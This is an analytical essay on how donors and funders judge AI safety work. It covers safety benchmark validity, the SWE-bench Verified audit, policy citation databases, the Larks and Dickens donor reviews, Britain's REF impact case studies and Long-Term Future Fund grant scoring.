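Wang and colleagues also found that R-Judge passes or fails a test like the one in *Safetywashing* depending on which of its scores one uses. F1 correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a general knowledge test, but the share of safe records correctly identified correlated at only 0.16. The second correlation was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models, and it fell as they added more. They ran each model once and call their analyses exploratory. But the drop is a reason for caution about all such studies, including the original one with its 26 models, because a correlation depends on which models are tested as well as on the benchmark.

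In the larger study, Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for their main analysis. They sorted the benchmarks by what each is supposed to measure, then checked whether benchmarks with the same label rank models in a similar order. Capability benchmarks mostly did, but safety benchmarks often didn't. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to others with their own label, which partly supports *Safetywashing*.

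Their clearest example is BBQ, a test of social bias. One question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Companies releasing a new model often report this score as their only measure of bias.

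Test format (multiple choice, exact answers or an AI judge) also mattered. Whether two benchmarks shared a format predicted how similar their rankings were about twice as strongly as whether they were supposed to measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that safety benchmarks are badly made, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that needn't be correlated. Their comparison also doesn't control for general ability, which may affect many scores at once. Either way, when a group reports better results on "bias" or "refusal", a donor learns only that the model improved on one particular test, and it might do no better on another test with the same name.

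Even a valid test may be a poor measure of how much harm a model could do. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 agent benchmarks and finds that few weight failures by severity. A donor who cares about the chance of a disaster would want that weighting most of all. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) review 210 safety benchmarks and call for tying what the tests measure more closely to established risk management methods.

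### A trusted coding test

A benchmark that works at first can also stop working later. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI models can fix real software faults. It measures capability, but it matters for safety because OpenAI tracks how quickly such abilities grow as part of its framework for managing severe risks. OpenAI built it in 2024 to fix an earlier benchmark. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the resulting set of 500 became a standard part of model announcements.

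OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). Some tests checked for details that the task never mentioned. In one case, a correct solution failed unless it named a new function `get_annotation`. Because OpenAI audited only the hard problems, the share for the whole benchmark may be much lower, but the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16% of its 500.

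The problems had also leaked into training data. OpenAI tested its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce parts of the original solutions or task descriptions from memory. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected exposure to the test. It stopped reporting the score and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. Leading models' scores on that benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited it in a similar way. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

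OpenAI sells models that compete on these scores, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people use, but it published examples that others can check. The audit took repeated rounds of expert review, even though three experts had already approved each problem in the benchmark. Few safety benchmarks get that much scrutiny. Praise for SWE-bench Verified was justified in 2024, but an evaluator who relied on its scores in 2026 would have been misled. Judgments of technical work can therefore depend on when they are made, as they did for health care reform.

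### Citations in policy documents

Policy work adds to these counts only when it leads to an academic publication. A citation in a government report seems like a fairer unit, because officials can cite both a benchmark paper and a think tank's proposal in the same report. Overton, a subscription database launched in 2019, collects such citations on a large scale.

Overton collects documents, written mainly for or by policymakers, from the organisations that publish them. In *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed the 17.5 million documents from 2,534 sources that Overton held as of June 2025. Governments supplied 85.7% of the documents, intergovernmental organisations 8.0% and think tanks 6.0%.

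Software then scans each document for passages that look like references and picks out details such as the title, source and year. It searches for these in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, to find the work's DOI, a permanent identifier. It runs a similar search for references to other policy documents already in Overton. A benchmark paper will usually be counted as a scholarly reference and a think tank's report as a policy reference. Overton accepts missing some references to avoid recording wrong ones, so its totals are probably too low. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022) notes that a scholarly reference in Overton must have a DOI, so the undercount may be especially large for AI safety, where researchers publish much of their work as preprints and blog posts.

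Murat and colleagues found scholarly references in only 7.7% of policy documents, though one document had 14,633. In a simple citation count, a paper on that list gets the same credit as the only paper cited in a short memo.

Citation rates also vary by source, with only 4.7% of government documents citing any scholarship, compared with 31.0% of think tank documents. Given the number of documents from each source, governments produced only about half of the documents that cite research, and think tanks about a quarter. A "policy citation" may therefore come from another group trying to influence officials. An evaluator can limit the search to government documents, but that removes many of the citations and leaves documents that rarely cite scholarship.

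Coverage is also uneven across countries and languages. The United States accounts for 40.0% of the documents, while Asia, Africa and Latin America have comparatively few. English documents make up 67.1% of the database but contain 83.3% of the scholarly references. Japan has many documents in the database but few recorded references. Murat and colleagues think one reason is that the software handles Japanese and Chinese reference styles poorly, along with local research without a DOI. A paper that shaped a rule in China or Japan is therefore less likely to be counted than one mentioned in passing in a Brussels report.

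How often documents cite research also depends on their subject, with those about health and the economy citing it most often and those about law least. This is a serious drawback when citations are used to judge work on AI legislation, since bills seldom have footnotes.

Attempts to check such databases give them limited support. Murat and colleagues describe two earlier studies that used Altmetric, an older database. One found policy citations for 0.32% of papers published between 2000 and 2014, and the other for 1.12% of papers from 2012 to 2018. The climate study, which used Overton, found them for nearly 5% of the papers with a DOI in Scopus, a large academic index. The studies covered different papers and years, but part of the difference probably comes from how many documents each database holds rather than from the papers' influence.

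A better check is to compare the citations with other evidence of influence. Szomszor and Adie (2022), in *Overton*, compared them with outcomes researchers reported to British funders, and with reviewers' ratings of case studies of influence in Britain's national research assessment. They concluded that the Overton database could help evaluators in some fields, such as health, economics, social care and the environment. Adie works for Overton. AI is not among the fields they listed, and Murat and colleagues don't report it separately, so anyone who used Overton to rank AI safety groups would be relying on evidence from other fields.

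Even a correctly matched citation is weak evidence of the research's effect on policy. An official may read a paper and change a rule because of it, or may decide on the rule first and cite the paper to make the decision look well supported. The database records both citations the same way. Citation counts can also miss research that officials used, because, as Murat and colleagues point out, officials may consult research and leave it out of the final text. They recommend interviewing policymakers to find out how often this happens.

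Policy citation counts miss private advice because it leaves no publication to cite. The line that the Center for AI Policy says it added to a bill would score zero, and so would GovAI's conversations with officials who were drafting policy. A funder that used policy citations as its common unit would therefore favour the policy groups that publish, and might push the others to write more reports and spend less time talking to officials.

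Policy citations are more useful as a list of places to look than as a count. An evaluator can read ten citing passages in an afternoon, discard those that mention the work only in passing, and ask the officials who wrote the rest what they would have written without it.

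## A yearly review of AI safety charities by published output, 2016–2021

Every year from 2016 to 2021, a donor with a background in professional investment, writing under the pseudonym Larks, reviewed the organisations working on AI risk. Larks read AI safety papers, which is slower than counting them, and ended each review by saying where the next donation would go. Larks compared the job to GiveWell's work on health charities and to that of an analyst who advises investors. Larks aimed to judge what each organisation had produced in a year and weigh it against the organisation's budget, as a rough guide to cost-effectiveness.

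### From papers to a donation

The 2018 edition had entries for 18 organisations, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the mathematics of AI agents, to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which wrote more about strategy. (Existential risks are those that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future.) By 2021 there were 31 entries, including GovAI, several other policy groups, and eight funders or support organisations.

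For each edition, Larks gathered papers published from December to November, picked the ones that seemed most relevant, and wrote a short verdict on each, typically explaining the argument and whether it would be new to people in the field. Larks generally took proofs and simulations on trust. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, published so much that Larks covered only a sample, but Larks reviewed all the work of a group with a single report. In that respect, groups that published little fared better than they would have under a plain count of papers.

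Larks also asked the organisations about their finances and estimated how long each could keep going. In 2021, Larks divided each organisation's cash and pledged grants by its budget for the next year. CHAI had about $11 million, enough for more than six years at its planned spending of $1.75 million a year. AI Impacts, a small group that studies how AI might develop, had $340,000, enough for about half a year at the $650,000 a year it hoped to spend. Larks treated the result as a measure of how urgently a group needed money, so a group that did excellent work could still be a poor choice for donors if it already had enough.

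No formula combined the verdicts with the finances. Larks admitted in 2018 to having failed once again to reduce the choice to a science, and weighed each group's productivity against its resources by judgement. The final decision appeared in a simple cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first. Decoded, the 2018 decision included these five organisations:

| Organisation | Main work | Larks's view in 2018 | Donation |
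|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | Technical papers | Impressive quality and volume | Yes |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) | Strategy papers | High output on a very small budget | Yes |
| CSER | Strategy papers and outreach | Weaker than GCRI for its cost | No |
| MIRI | Mathematics, mostly unpublished | Groundbreaking in the past, now impossible to judge | No |
| Ought | Experiments and software | Very valuable, but slightly less in need of money | No |

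One of the two donations went to a group that mainly wrote about strategy, and MIRI, a technical group Larks had supported for years, got nothing. Ought tested ways of breaking hard questions into easy ones and didn't focus on publishing papers. Larks found it harder to assess for that reason, but described this as a gap in their own knowledge and gave a financial reason for not donating to it.

### Two reasons for leaving out outreach

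Larks judged papers and gave no separate score for outreach, partly because of legibility. Larks wrote that papers are much easier to measure and that, although interest in AI safety had grown a great deal, it was hard to work out who deserved the credit.

The rest of Larks's explanation was unrelated to measurement. Larks believed that governments consult experts when making policy on technical subjects, so no useful AI policy would pass until leading AI researchers agreed it was needed. Pushing for regulation before then might turn those researchers against safety, much as climate change politics had split people into camps. Larks thought that policy outreach to the general public probably did more harm than good. On this view, a complete record of an advocate's conversations with officials wouldn't have raised the advocate's score much, and for some campaigns it would have lowered it.

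Larks held both views, so legibility bias alone can't explain the missing outreach. A donor who held only the first view would have had good reason to look for other evidence, for instance by interviewing officials, but Larks had little reason to do so.

The method could still treat outreach unfairly, because a group's budget pays for everything it does, while the output Larks compared with it was mostly papers. If a group spends half of a $1 million budget on papers and half on advising officials, its papers will look twice as expensive as they were. This may have affected CSER, since Larks noted that its strategic work was tied to outreach such as lobbying the British government. But CSER's budget was about $1 million, and GCRI had spent about $140,000. If the two produced equal amounts of research, which Larks thought possible, outreach would have to account for about 86% of CSER's budget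 to explain the whole difference in spending.

Rewarding papers for being easy to judge would sometimes have favoured strategy and policy work over technical research. Larks, who was not a technical expert, found papers in ordinary prose easier to understand and evaluate than technical ones, yet the technical ones seemed much more valuable, which Larks called a paradox.

### Research that nobody outside could read

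MIRI announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its results secret unless it had a specific reason to release them, because some findings might help people build dangerous AI. This left Larks with the same problem that confidential lobbying creates. Charlatans can exploit donors who pay for secret work on trust, and a group that publishes nothing may have found nothing. But requiring publication gives researchers a financial reason to reveal dangerous ideas.

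Larks suggested that large donors could read the secret research and vouch for it to everyone else, but saw no sign that MIRI had arranged this. Larks stopped donating, partly because of the lack of disclosure and partly because MIRI already had a large budget and reserves. In December 2020 MIRI announced that it was winding down the research directions it had launched in 2017 because their results had been disappointing. Larks had already given the secret work little credit, so the news hardly changed the assessment. This is only one case, but a heavy discount for unseen work seems to have been about right.

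Larks did accept private evidence when someone offered it. In 2021 Larks gave the donation to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individual researchers and small projects. The fund's public records were poor, and the total on its website was about eight months and $3.5 million out of date. But it had shown Larks drafts about its recent grants, which Larks considered adequate. It was also the clear favourite when Larks asked the organisations which group other than themselves they most wanted funded. An advocacy group could in principle have done the same by showing a trusted reviewer its edits and correspondence in confidence.

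### How policy papers and policy groups fared

In 2021 Larks labelled each paper by topic, which allows a rough comparison of policy and technical work. Eighteen pieces had the policy label, and Larks called one of them excellent. It studied whether European competition law would let AI companies cooperate on safety. About 33 had technical labels such as interpretability or game theory, and Larks called three of them excellent. That is about 6% of the policy pieces and 9% of the technical ones, but with so few papers the difference could easily be chance.

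The 2018 edition had no such labels. None of the seven papers Larks called excellent was about policy. Five were technical, one was about ethics, and one surveyed the public's moral preferences about self-driving cars. Larks gave less weight to a policy report on the malicious use of AI, citing doubt that politicians could help with AI safety. That reason concerns the value of the work, not how visible its results were.

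Larks also praised policy groups for work that didn't appear in papers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, connects researchers with the British government, and Larks thought it unusually skilful at this even though the 2021 edition listed no research led by the centre. Larks called GovAI's papers "quite good", but GovAI wasn't actively asking for donations. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, had just received about $50 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety at the time. Many technical groups were also well funded, or were companies that didn't take donations. By then a small donor's choice depended more on which groups still needed money than on which had the best papers.

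### Why nobody does this permanently

The 2021 edition was the last, though Larks announced no end to the series and advertised for a research assistant for the following year. Larks reported having less free time as the field grew, and spending more of it collecting scattered facts than analysing them. Larks asked readers whether the review had informed their donations, but neither the 2018 nor the 2021 edition gives a figure for money it influenced. Researchers who commented on the last edition found it useful, but that isn't evidence that donors followed it.

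GiveWell has evaluated health charities for years, but charities concerned with the long-term future have no permanent equivalent, partly because evaluators are rarely independent. Larks cited another commentator, Linch, who said Open Philanthropy was so dominant that almost anyone able to do independent evaluation had taken its money or might want to. Larks had been strict about conflicts of interest in earlier years, but by 2021 had so many, some of them confidential, that readers were to assume a conflict with every organisation in the review. Larks also warned that the final choice wasn't a recommendation.

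Publishing criticism is also awkward in a small field. After the 2018 edition appeared, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups, asked Larks to remove the section about it, and Larks reluctantly agreed. Larks also followed an informal convention of not attacking weak research, despite having seen respected colleagues take seriously work that seemed worthless.

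Evaluation is possible without an institution. Nuño Sempere, an independent evaluator, published assessments of several of the same organisations and reviewed the outcomes of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2018 and 2019 grants. Paid staff could solve the problem of time, but the obvious candidate to pay them was the funder whose choices they would most need to examine. They would also need an audience of donors who still had real choices to make, and in 2021 Larks found few attractive funding opportunities.

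### A map of technical work

In 2023 an author who signs as Gavin and several collaborators compiled a "shallow review" of AI safety, an index of research agendas. Gavin contrasts it with the Larks reviews because it wasn't mainly meant to direct donations. A typical entry summarises an agenda in a sentence, explains how it is supposed to reduce risk, and lists some researchers, recent outputs, critics and funders. Many entries also include estimates of full-time staff and available funding. One gives an estimate of about 80 people trying to fully reconstruct the algorithms that neural networks learn, and another describes a one-person project with $86,000.

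These numbers measure what goes into research, so a donor can't tell from them how much good an agenda has done. Many entries have a question mark instead of a staff or funding figure, and Gavin warned that the index probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims. Still, the index addresses a problem that comes before scoring, because people in the field often don't know who is working on what.

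The index leaves out governance and advocacy because, according to Gavin, such work gets attention by its nature. Legibility bias might suggest the opposite reason, that the work is hard to see. Gavin's reason may have been true of public campaigns in 2023, but it hardly describes private advice to a legislator. The index also leaves out secret technical work and, as Gavin acknowledged, technical work for policy, such as ways to monitor computing power. Tests designed to support regulation get only a short note without staff or funding figures, even though the note describes them as arguably the most valuable work in the very short term. The Larks reviews had at least covered policy and technical groups in the same document.

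### A donor who preferred policy

The nearest policy counterpart was an analysis of where to give, published in November 2024 by another individual donor, Michael Dickens. He compared technical research with policy, then assessed the AI policy organisations he could find. He had once been more pessimistic about policy than about research. By 2024 he thought researchers were unlikely to solve alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) before superintelligent AI arrived, and he took support for bills such as SB 1047 as a sign that regulation had become possible. He was 80% confident that policy was the more promising approach.

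Dickens built a rough model to compare the two. He likened a donation to a vote, which matters only if it tips the result. A donation to research would matter only if, without it, total spending would have fallen just short of the cost of solving alignment. His median guesses were $100 billion for the cost and $1 billion for the spending, but he was very unsure of both, which makes a donor's chance of tipping the result much higher than the medians alone suggest. As an illustration, if each guess had a standard deviation of a factor of ten, spending would cover the cost about 8% of the time.

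Dickens's model, using inputs he called made up, rated a donation to policy about three times as cost-effective as one to research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000, while research came out ahead if the chance of solving alignment without government intervention was close to 50%. He also disclosed that he had chosen policy before building the model. If its result had contradicted that choice, he said, he would have changed the model unless he could find no reasonable way to make it fit, so the model is more an explanation of his preference than evidence for it.

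Larks and Dickens disagreed more about what the average research or policy project achieves than about particular groups. Larks relied on a theory of how governments treat technical subjects and Dickens on a forecast of how long alignment would take, and neither based the average on measured results.

Dickens spent one or two hours on each policy group and stopped as soon as he found a reason not to donate. He asked whether a group's proposals were concrete and dealt with the risk of extinction, whether it was willing to criticise AI companies, and whether it needed money. The Center for AI Policy did well because it had published model legislation with specific rules. Dickens gave the Center for AI Safety credit for drafting the original version of SB 1047, but thought it already had enough funding. He preferred to avoid groups funded by Open Philanthropy, which he thought had poor judgement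 on AI policy.

Other evaluators reached different conclusions. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, had recommended seven organisations, and three of them were Dickens's least favourite of all he reviewed. Such a large disagreement suggests that at least one set of ratings contained large errors, though some of it reflects different views about how to deal with AI companies.

Dickens also relied on documents when he assessed the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank whose government connections Larks had admired. He said that it both talked to policymakers and wrote reports, and that he would concentrate on the reports because they were easier to assess. After skimming a few, he was 75% confident that the two he discussed were not good, partly because they offered vague advice and relied on companies to comply voluntarily. He and Larks could both be right, since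 they were judging different parts of its work. Dickens refused to fund any group whose activities he couldn't work out, but he recognised that describing work to donors takes time away from doing it, and he said he had no solution.

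## Britain's Research Excellence Framework: policy influence scored beside papers

Dickens judged each policy group on whatever he could find in an hour or two, because the groups had no common form for describing their influence. British universities have one in the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a periodic assessment of their research. The UK's four public funding bodies for higher education first ran it in 2014 and repeated it in 2021. Universities describe how their research has affected the world outside academia, expert panels rate the descriptions, and the ratings make up a fixed share of the result. The next exercise finishes in 2029, and its results will guide the distribution of around £2 billion of public money a year.

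### A fixed share for influence

A university makes a separate submission for each subject, such as law or computer science. A panel rates the department's outputs (such as articles, books and software), the impact of its research outside academia, and its research environment, which includes staffing and facilities. The funding bodies set the weight of each element in advance.

| Exercise | Outputs | Impact outside academia | Research environment |
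|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 65% | 20% | 15% |
| 2021 | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| 2029 | 55% | 25% | 20% |

The weights for 2014 appear in REF 2014's *Assessment criteria and level definitions*, those for 2021 in REF 2021's *Guide to the REF results* (2022), and those for 2029 in REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025). An earlier plan for 2029 gave outputs 50%, but in December 2025 REF 2029 (2025) raised that to 55% and left impact at 25%. Outputs still count for ten percentage points less than in 2014, so the official weights haven't shifted towards publications.

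In 2021 universities submitted 185,594 outputs and 6,781 impact case studies. Under the weights above, one case study counted on average as much as eleven outputs. That gave departments a strong reason to document their influence, whereas Larks had no separate score for outreach.

Panels also read the outputs instead of counting them. According to REF 2021's *Panel criteria and working methods* (2019), the computer science panel could consult citation data as one sign of an output's importance. The law, politics and philosophy panels received no citation data, so nobody had to compare a law article with a machine learning paper by citations.

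A fixed weight prevents a shortage of evidence about influence from shifting the balance towards papers, but somebody still has to choose the weight. In the invented example of a benchmark and a campaign of equal value, the donor who counted only visible results gave the campaign $200,000 out of a million. Reserving 25% for policy work would have raised this to $250,000, still half of what the campaign deserved. A fixed weight also matters less when ratings hardly differ. If every department in a subject earned the same impact rating, the ranking would depend only on outputs and environment.

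The REF's 25% for impact covers effects on health, culture, business and much else besides policy, so a computer science department can earn its impact rating with software that companies use. Policy influence doesn't compete with papers for that share, but it does compete with other kinds of influence that may be easier to prove.

### From claim to rating

Suppose researchers in a law department studied how regulators could inspect AI companies, and a ministry later adopted an inspection rule. To get credit, the department writes an impact case study. The limit was five pages in 2021 and is 2,200 words for 2029, with about 100 words suggested for a summary, 600 for the research and 1,500 for the impact.

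The department first has to name a specific change, say when it happened, and identify who benefited. Influence on other academics doesn't count. For the 2029 exercise, the change must fall between August 2020 and July 2028, but the research can date back to 2008, so a paper can earn credit for a rule adopted almost twenty years after it was published. Panels ignore effects that a department only expects.

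Next, the department cites up to six pieces of research and explains how they led to the rule. REF 2029's guidance on case studies (2025) requires a "distinct and material contribution", meaning that without the research the change would not have happened or would have been significantly smaller. A case that fails this test of counterfactual impact gets the lowest grade, unclassified. Several universities can pass the test for the same change without having to divide the credit.

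The department can then list up to ten outside sources, such as government reports or officials willing to confirm its account. Panels normally judge the case from its text, without reading these sources, which are used only to audit a sample of cases and any others that a panel queries. Under the guidance, departments should write so that panels can judge the case "without making inferences" or relying on what their members already know.

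One possible source is a testimonial, a statement from someone who used or benefited from the research. Under the 2021 criteria, testimonials should mainly state facts, and the case study should make clear whether each testimonial's writer took part in the change or only observed it. In slides for a public meeting, REF 2029 (2026) said it preferred no more than one testimonial per organisation.

Unlike a citation, a testimonial can include an official's account of what she would have done without the research. Her account may still be unreliable, because she may not know or may be generous to a researcher she likes. The university also chooses whom to ask and can leave out an unhelpful reply.

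Finally, a panel of academics and people outside universities who work with research rates the case on reach and significance. Reach is the extent and variety of the people or organisations affected, relative to those who could have been. It doesn't depend on absolute numbers or geography, so a rule that covers all five companies in a small industry can have great reach. Significance is how much the change affected them. The panel judges both together and awards four stars for "outstanding" impact, three for "very considerable", two for "considerable" and one for "recognised but modest".

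If the law department submits two cases, one rated four stars and the other three, half of its impact profile is four-star and half is three-star. The REF publishes this profile but not the rating of each case, so outsiders can work out an individual rating only when all of a department's cases got the same one.

The 2021 criteria also allow credit for research that helped to stop a proposed policy, or that contributed to public debate even though the intended audience didn't act on it. Under rules like these, researchers whose work informed the debate over SB 1047 could have claimed some impact despite the governor's veto.

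### Confidential cases

The REF also has a procedure for assessing confidential influence. REF 2021's *Guidance on redacting impact case studies for publication* explains that universities could black out parts of a case study in the public database or mark the whole document "not for publication". The panel still assessed the full version. Acceptable reasons included commercial secrets, security, breach of confidence and the premature release of information about public policy. The REF didn't publish the supporting evidence for any case, and every panel member had a duty of confidentiality.

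The arrangements for 2029 are similar. A university can name panel members who have a conflict of interest, and the REF team will keep the case from them. After the assessment, the team destroys the unpublished material. For classified government work, the REF director can arrange for assessors with security clearance to read the case.

Larks wanted a similar arrangement for MIRI's secret research, in which a trusted reader could vouch for the work to everyone else. The Center for AI Policy could have used one to tell assessors, but not the public, which congressional offices had accepted its edits.

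However, a university can submit confidential material for 2029 only with prior permission from the organisation concerned. A congressional office that wants to hide its use of a lobbyist's wording might refuse, even if the readers promised secrecy. Somebody also has to be willing to confirm the story if auditors ask. The public can't check the panel's judgement, so the arrangement works only if people trust the panel. A national body with hundreds of assessors can earn that trust more easily than reviewers in AI safety, where Larks had a possible conflict of interest for every organisation in the review.

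### Oxford's case on advanced AI

For the 2021 exercise, the University of Oxford submitted a philosophy case about AI. It concerned the work of Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's long-term future. His bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) summarised his academic research on the dangers of highly advanced AI. Oxford claimed that the book and work by others at the institute had changed public understanding of these dangers and led to new AI policy. The REF 2021 record dates this impact from 2014 to the end of 2020.

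The summary supports this by saying that the book had sold over 250,000 copies and that media coverage had carried its ideas to more than seven million people online. These figures are good evidence that many people came across Bostrom's ideas, but weak evidence that policy changed. The 2021 criteria likewise call for evidence of impact as distinct from evidence of dissemination. They give the example of attendance at an event, which can indicate reach but can't show significance by itself.

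A sceptic could therefore ask which policies changed, and which passages in them would have been different without the research. AI advanced quickly between 2014 and 2020, and other people were warning about it, so officials might have taken an interest anyway. A statement from one official who read the book before drafting a particular passage would be more useful evidence than another 100,000 sales.

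Oxford had submitted Bostrom's work before. Its case for 2014, *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, claimed "considerable impact on policy" and cited his invitations to advise government departments and insurers, along with public lectures and interviews. Officials evidently wanted to hear from him, but the invitations don't show that anyone followed his advice. The later case at least claims that policy changed, which an auditor could check with a government.

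Cambridge submitted a case about CSER, the risk research centre that Larks had compared with GCRI. The REF 2021 record cites a report on the malicious use of AI, which came from a workshop that CSER organised with Bostrom's institute. In *Existential risk*, a public summary of the case, the university claims that CSER's work led governments and AI businesses to pay more attention to existential risks and introduce measures to reduce them.

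A REF panel can give a high rating to research that changed a policy even if nobody yet knows whether the policy makes people safer. The panel therefore doesn't have to settle whether politicians can help with AI safety, which Larks had doubted. A donor who used REF ratings to choose between policy groups would learn something about their influence, but would still have to judge whether that influence was good.

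### Which influence universities submit

Universities choose which cases to enter. For 2029, a department with between 20 and 40 full-time staff must submit three, and the guidance advises it to pick the strongest rather than a representative sample. *Data enhancement and analysis of the REF 2021 impact case studies*, a study from the national research funding agency, UKRI, examined more than 6,000 cases and found 79 topics, from cancer diagnosis to cyber security. This range shows that universities can document many kinds of influence, but a study of submitted cases can't show what they left out.

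When the REF team consulted universities about the 2029 exercise, it learned that some departments had held back potentially excellent cases that centered on working closely with the public or officials, because the form didn't specifically ask about such work. The team doesn't say how many cases were held back. It kept the form for 2029 but now explicitly invites departments to describe this work.

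The star ratings can also push departments towards influence that is easy to prove. Suppose the law department has room for one more case. It could submit a training manual that a professional body confirms it adopted, with a 90% chance of four stars. Or it could submit research that may have persuaded a ministry to stop using a dangerous AI system. The research is worth a hundred times as much if the claim is true, but there is only a 30% chance that the panel will accept it and award four stars. The department should submit the manual, because four stars is the maximum however valuable the impact. The panel would then never assess the more valuable work, even if it rated every submitted case fairly.

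Impact can be easy to prove without numbers. *How do museums help societal impact*, a study of 2021 cases involving museums and galleries, found that 40% of the evidence in arts cases came from testimonials and 20% from audience statistics or feedback. Officials may be less willing than museum directors to give a statement, since a minister may not want to admit where a policy came from.

Presentation may also affect ratings. Bournemouth University's *New study published comparing high scoring and low scoring impact case studies* (2020) describes a comparison of cases from the 2014 exercise. The two groups differed in language and content, and the high-scoring cases expressed less uncertainty than academic writing usually does. This doesn't show that confidence raised their scores, since low-scoring cases may have sounded just as sure. But if panels do reward confidence, they penalise honest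 policy researchers who admit that a minister might have acted anyway. The researchers hoped the comparison would help people write more effective case studies, which a university can do without having any more influence.

Panel members preparing for 2029 have similar worries about research environment statements. In Times Higher Education's *Fears over ‘polishing’ of REF statements spark audit calls*, one professor expects AI tools to make these statements indistinguishable. Simon Green of the University of Salford, who served on a pilot panel, warns that auditors will struggle to prove misrepresentation unless the breach is very technical. Case studies are easier to audit because they name a specific change and outside sources. But auditors would still find it hard to refute a claim that a paper "informed" a minister's thinking.

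The official criteria address much of this, stating that panels prefer no type of evidence over another and that research can affect policy indirectly. Research users have an equal say with academics in rating impact, and some of them may know how government makes decisions. Refusing to guess at hidden influence also protects little-known researchers, because panels that filled gaps in the evidence from their own knowledge would probably favour famous ones.

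These are good reasons, but neutrality between types of evidence doesn't help work that has no evidence. A panel that judges only the text scores hidden influence as zero, like the donor who counted only visible results, instead of starting from an average for policy work and adjusting. A public body that has to justify its decisions to 157 universities may have little choice. A private donor can take a chance on a group, so it has more freedom to estimate what a case study leaves out.

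The method takes a lot of work. At five pages each, the 6,781 case studies of 2021 would fill nearly 34,000 pages, and each one required someone to collect evidence. To reduce the burden, the funding bodies now let the smallest departments submit one case instead of two. AI safety is a much smaller field. If each of the 31 organisations in Larks's last review had written one five-page case study, a donor would have had 155 pages to read. The organisations would have done most of the work, a problem Dickens recognised when he asked policy groups to explain themselves.

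### The link to research

Influence counts in the REF only if it comes from research. A university can earn credit for an academic who advises a minister if the advice, or her appointment as adviser, drew at least partly on the university's research. It gets no credit if she persuades the minister only through good judgement or long acquaintance. A line edit like the Center for AI Policy's would be graded unclassified without research behind it, even if the bill's sponsor confirmed the edit in a letter.

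The REF requires an investigation that reached new findings, but those findings don't have to be published. A confidential report qualifies for 2029 if the researchers lodged it with the body it was for, and the 2021 criteria also accepted confidential reports.

Under the 2014 definitions, the research also had to be "excellent". In 2021, the research as a whole had to merit at least two stars, the level for work of internationally recognised quality. The 2029 rules drop this threshold, which the REF team considered burdensome and unfair to valuable local research. Advocacy without research still can't score, but a modest report that helped a regulator write an AI rule could now support a four-star case, even if academics would have given the report one star.

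That restriction makes sense for an assessment meant to fund research. An AI safety donor who wants better laws has no such reason to exclude advocates, and could adopt the fixed weight and the confidential readers without the restriction. Keeping it would give policy groups a reason to write a paper before giving any advice. Writing the paper would improve some of the advice, but might only delay it when an official needs an answer within days.

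## How AI safety funders rate research and policy applications

AI safety funders judge applications much less formally than a REF panel does. Decisions rest mostly on what individual grantmakers think of an application, so they choose how much weight to give a countable result such as a popular benchmark. Funders differ in who judges applications and how much of that judgment they write down.

### Three ways to judge an application

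In the year to March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund received 878 applications and funded 263, with an average grant of about $34,600. The fund explained in August 2023 that one fund manager took charge of each application, weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost, and gave it a single score from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund supported projects whose average score was above a threshold.

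The average score an application needed depended on how much money the fund had. The threshold was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023, when good applications were plentiful and donations scarce. The same application, with an average of 2.6, would have passed in June 2023 and failed in August.

When scoring applications, managers mainly tried to judge how likely each was to reach the threshold, and they took less care over scores far above or below it. The scores didn't estimate how much good a project would do per dollar, so a project with a 4 was not necessarily twice as good as one with a 2. Managers didn't rate papers, citations or policy changes separately. Linch Zhang, one of the managers, listed things that would help a borderline application from a recent graduate, including signs of dedication, exceptional talent and a stronger track record.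 Publications can most easily help with the track record, where someone who has advised officials in confidence may have little to show.

To show donors what their money would fund, the fund wrote 20 fictional grants based on real applications and sorted them into five tiers. The bottom tier included $2,000 for a student to present a paper at a prestigious conference, although the managers didn't think the research would have much impact. A $50,000 fellowship for a consultant to advise an American think tank on a new existential risk division was three tiers higher. If the fund had ranked the two grants by number of publications, the student's would probably have come out ahead.

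The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is closing. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that other grantmakers have set up large programmes in several areas, including technical safety and policy. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time team. EA Funds says the new fund will focus on technical safety and AI governance, give money early and quickly, and tolerate failure.

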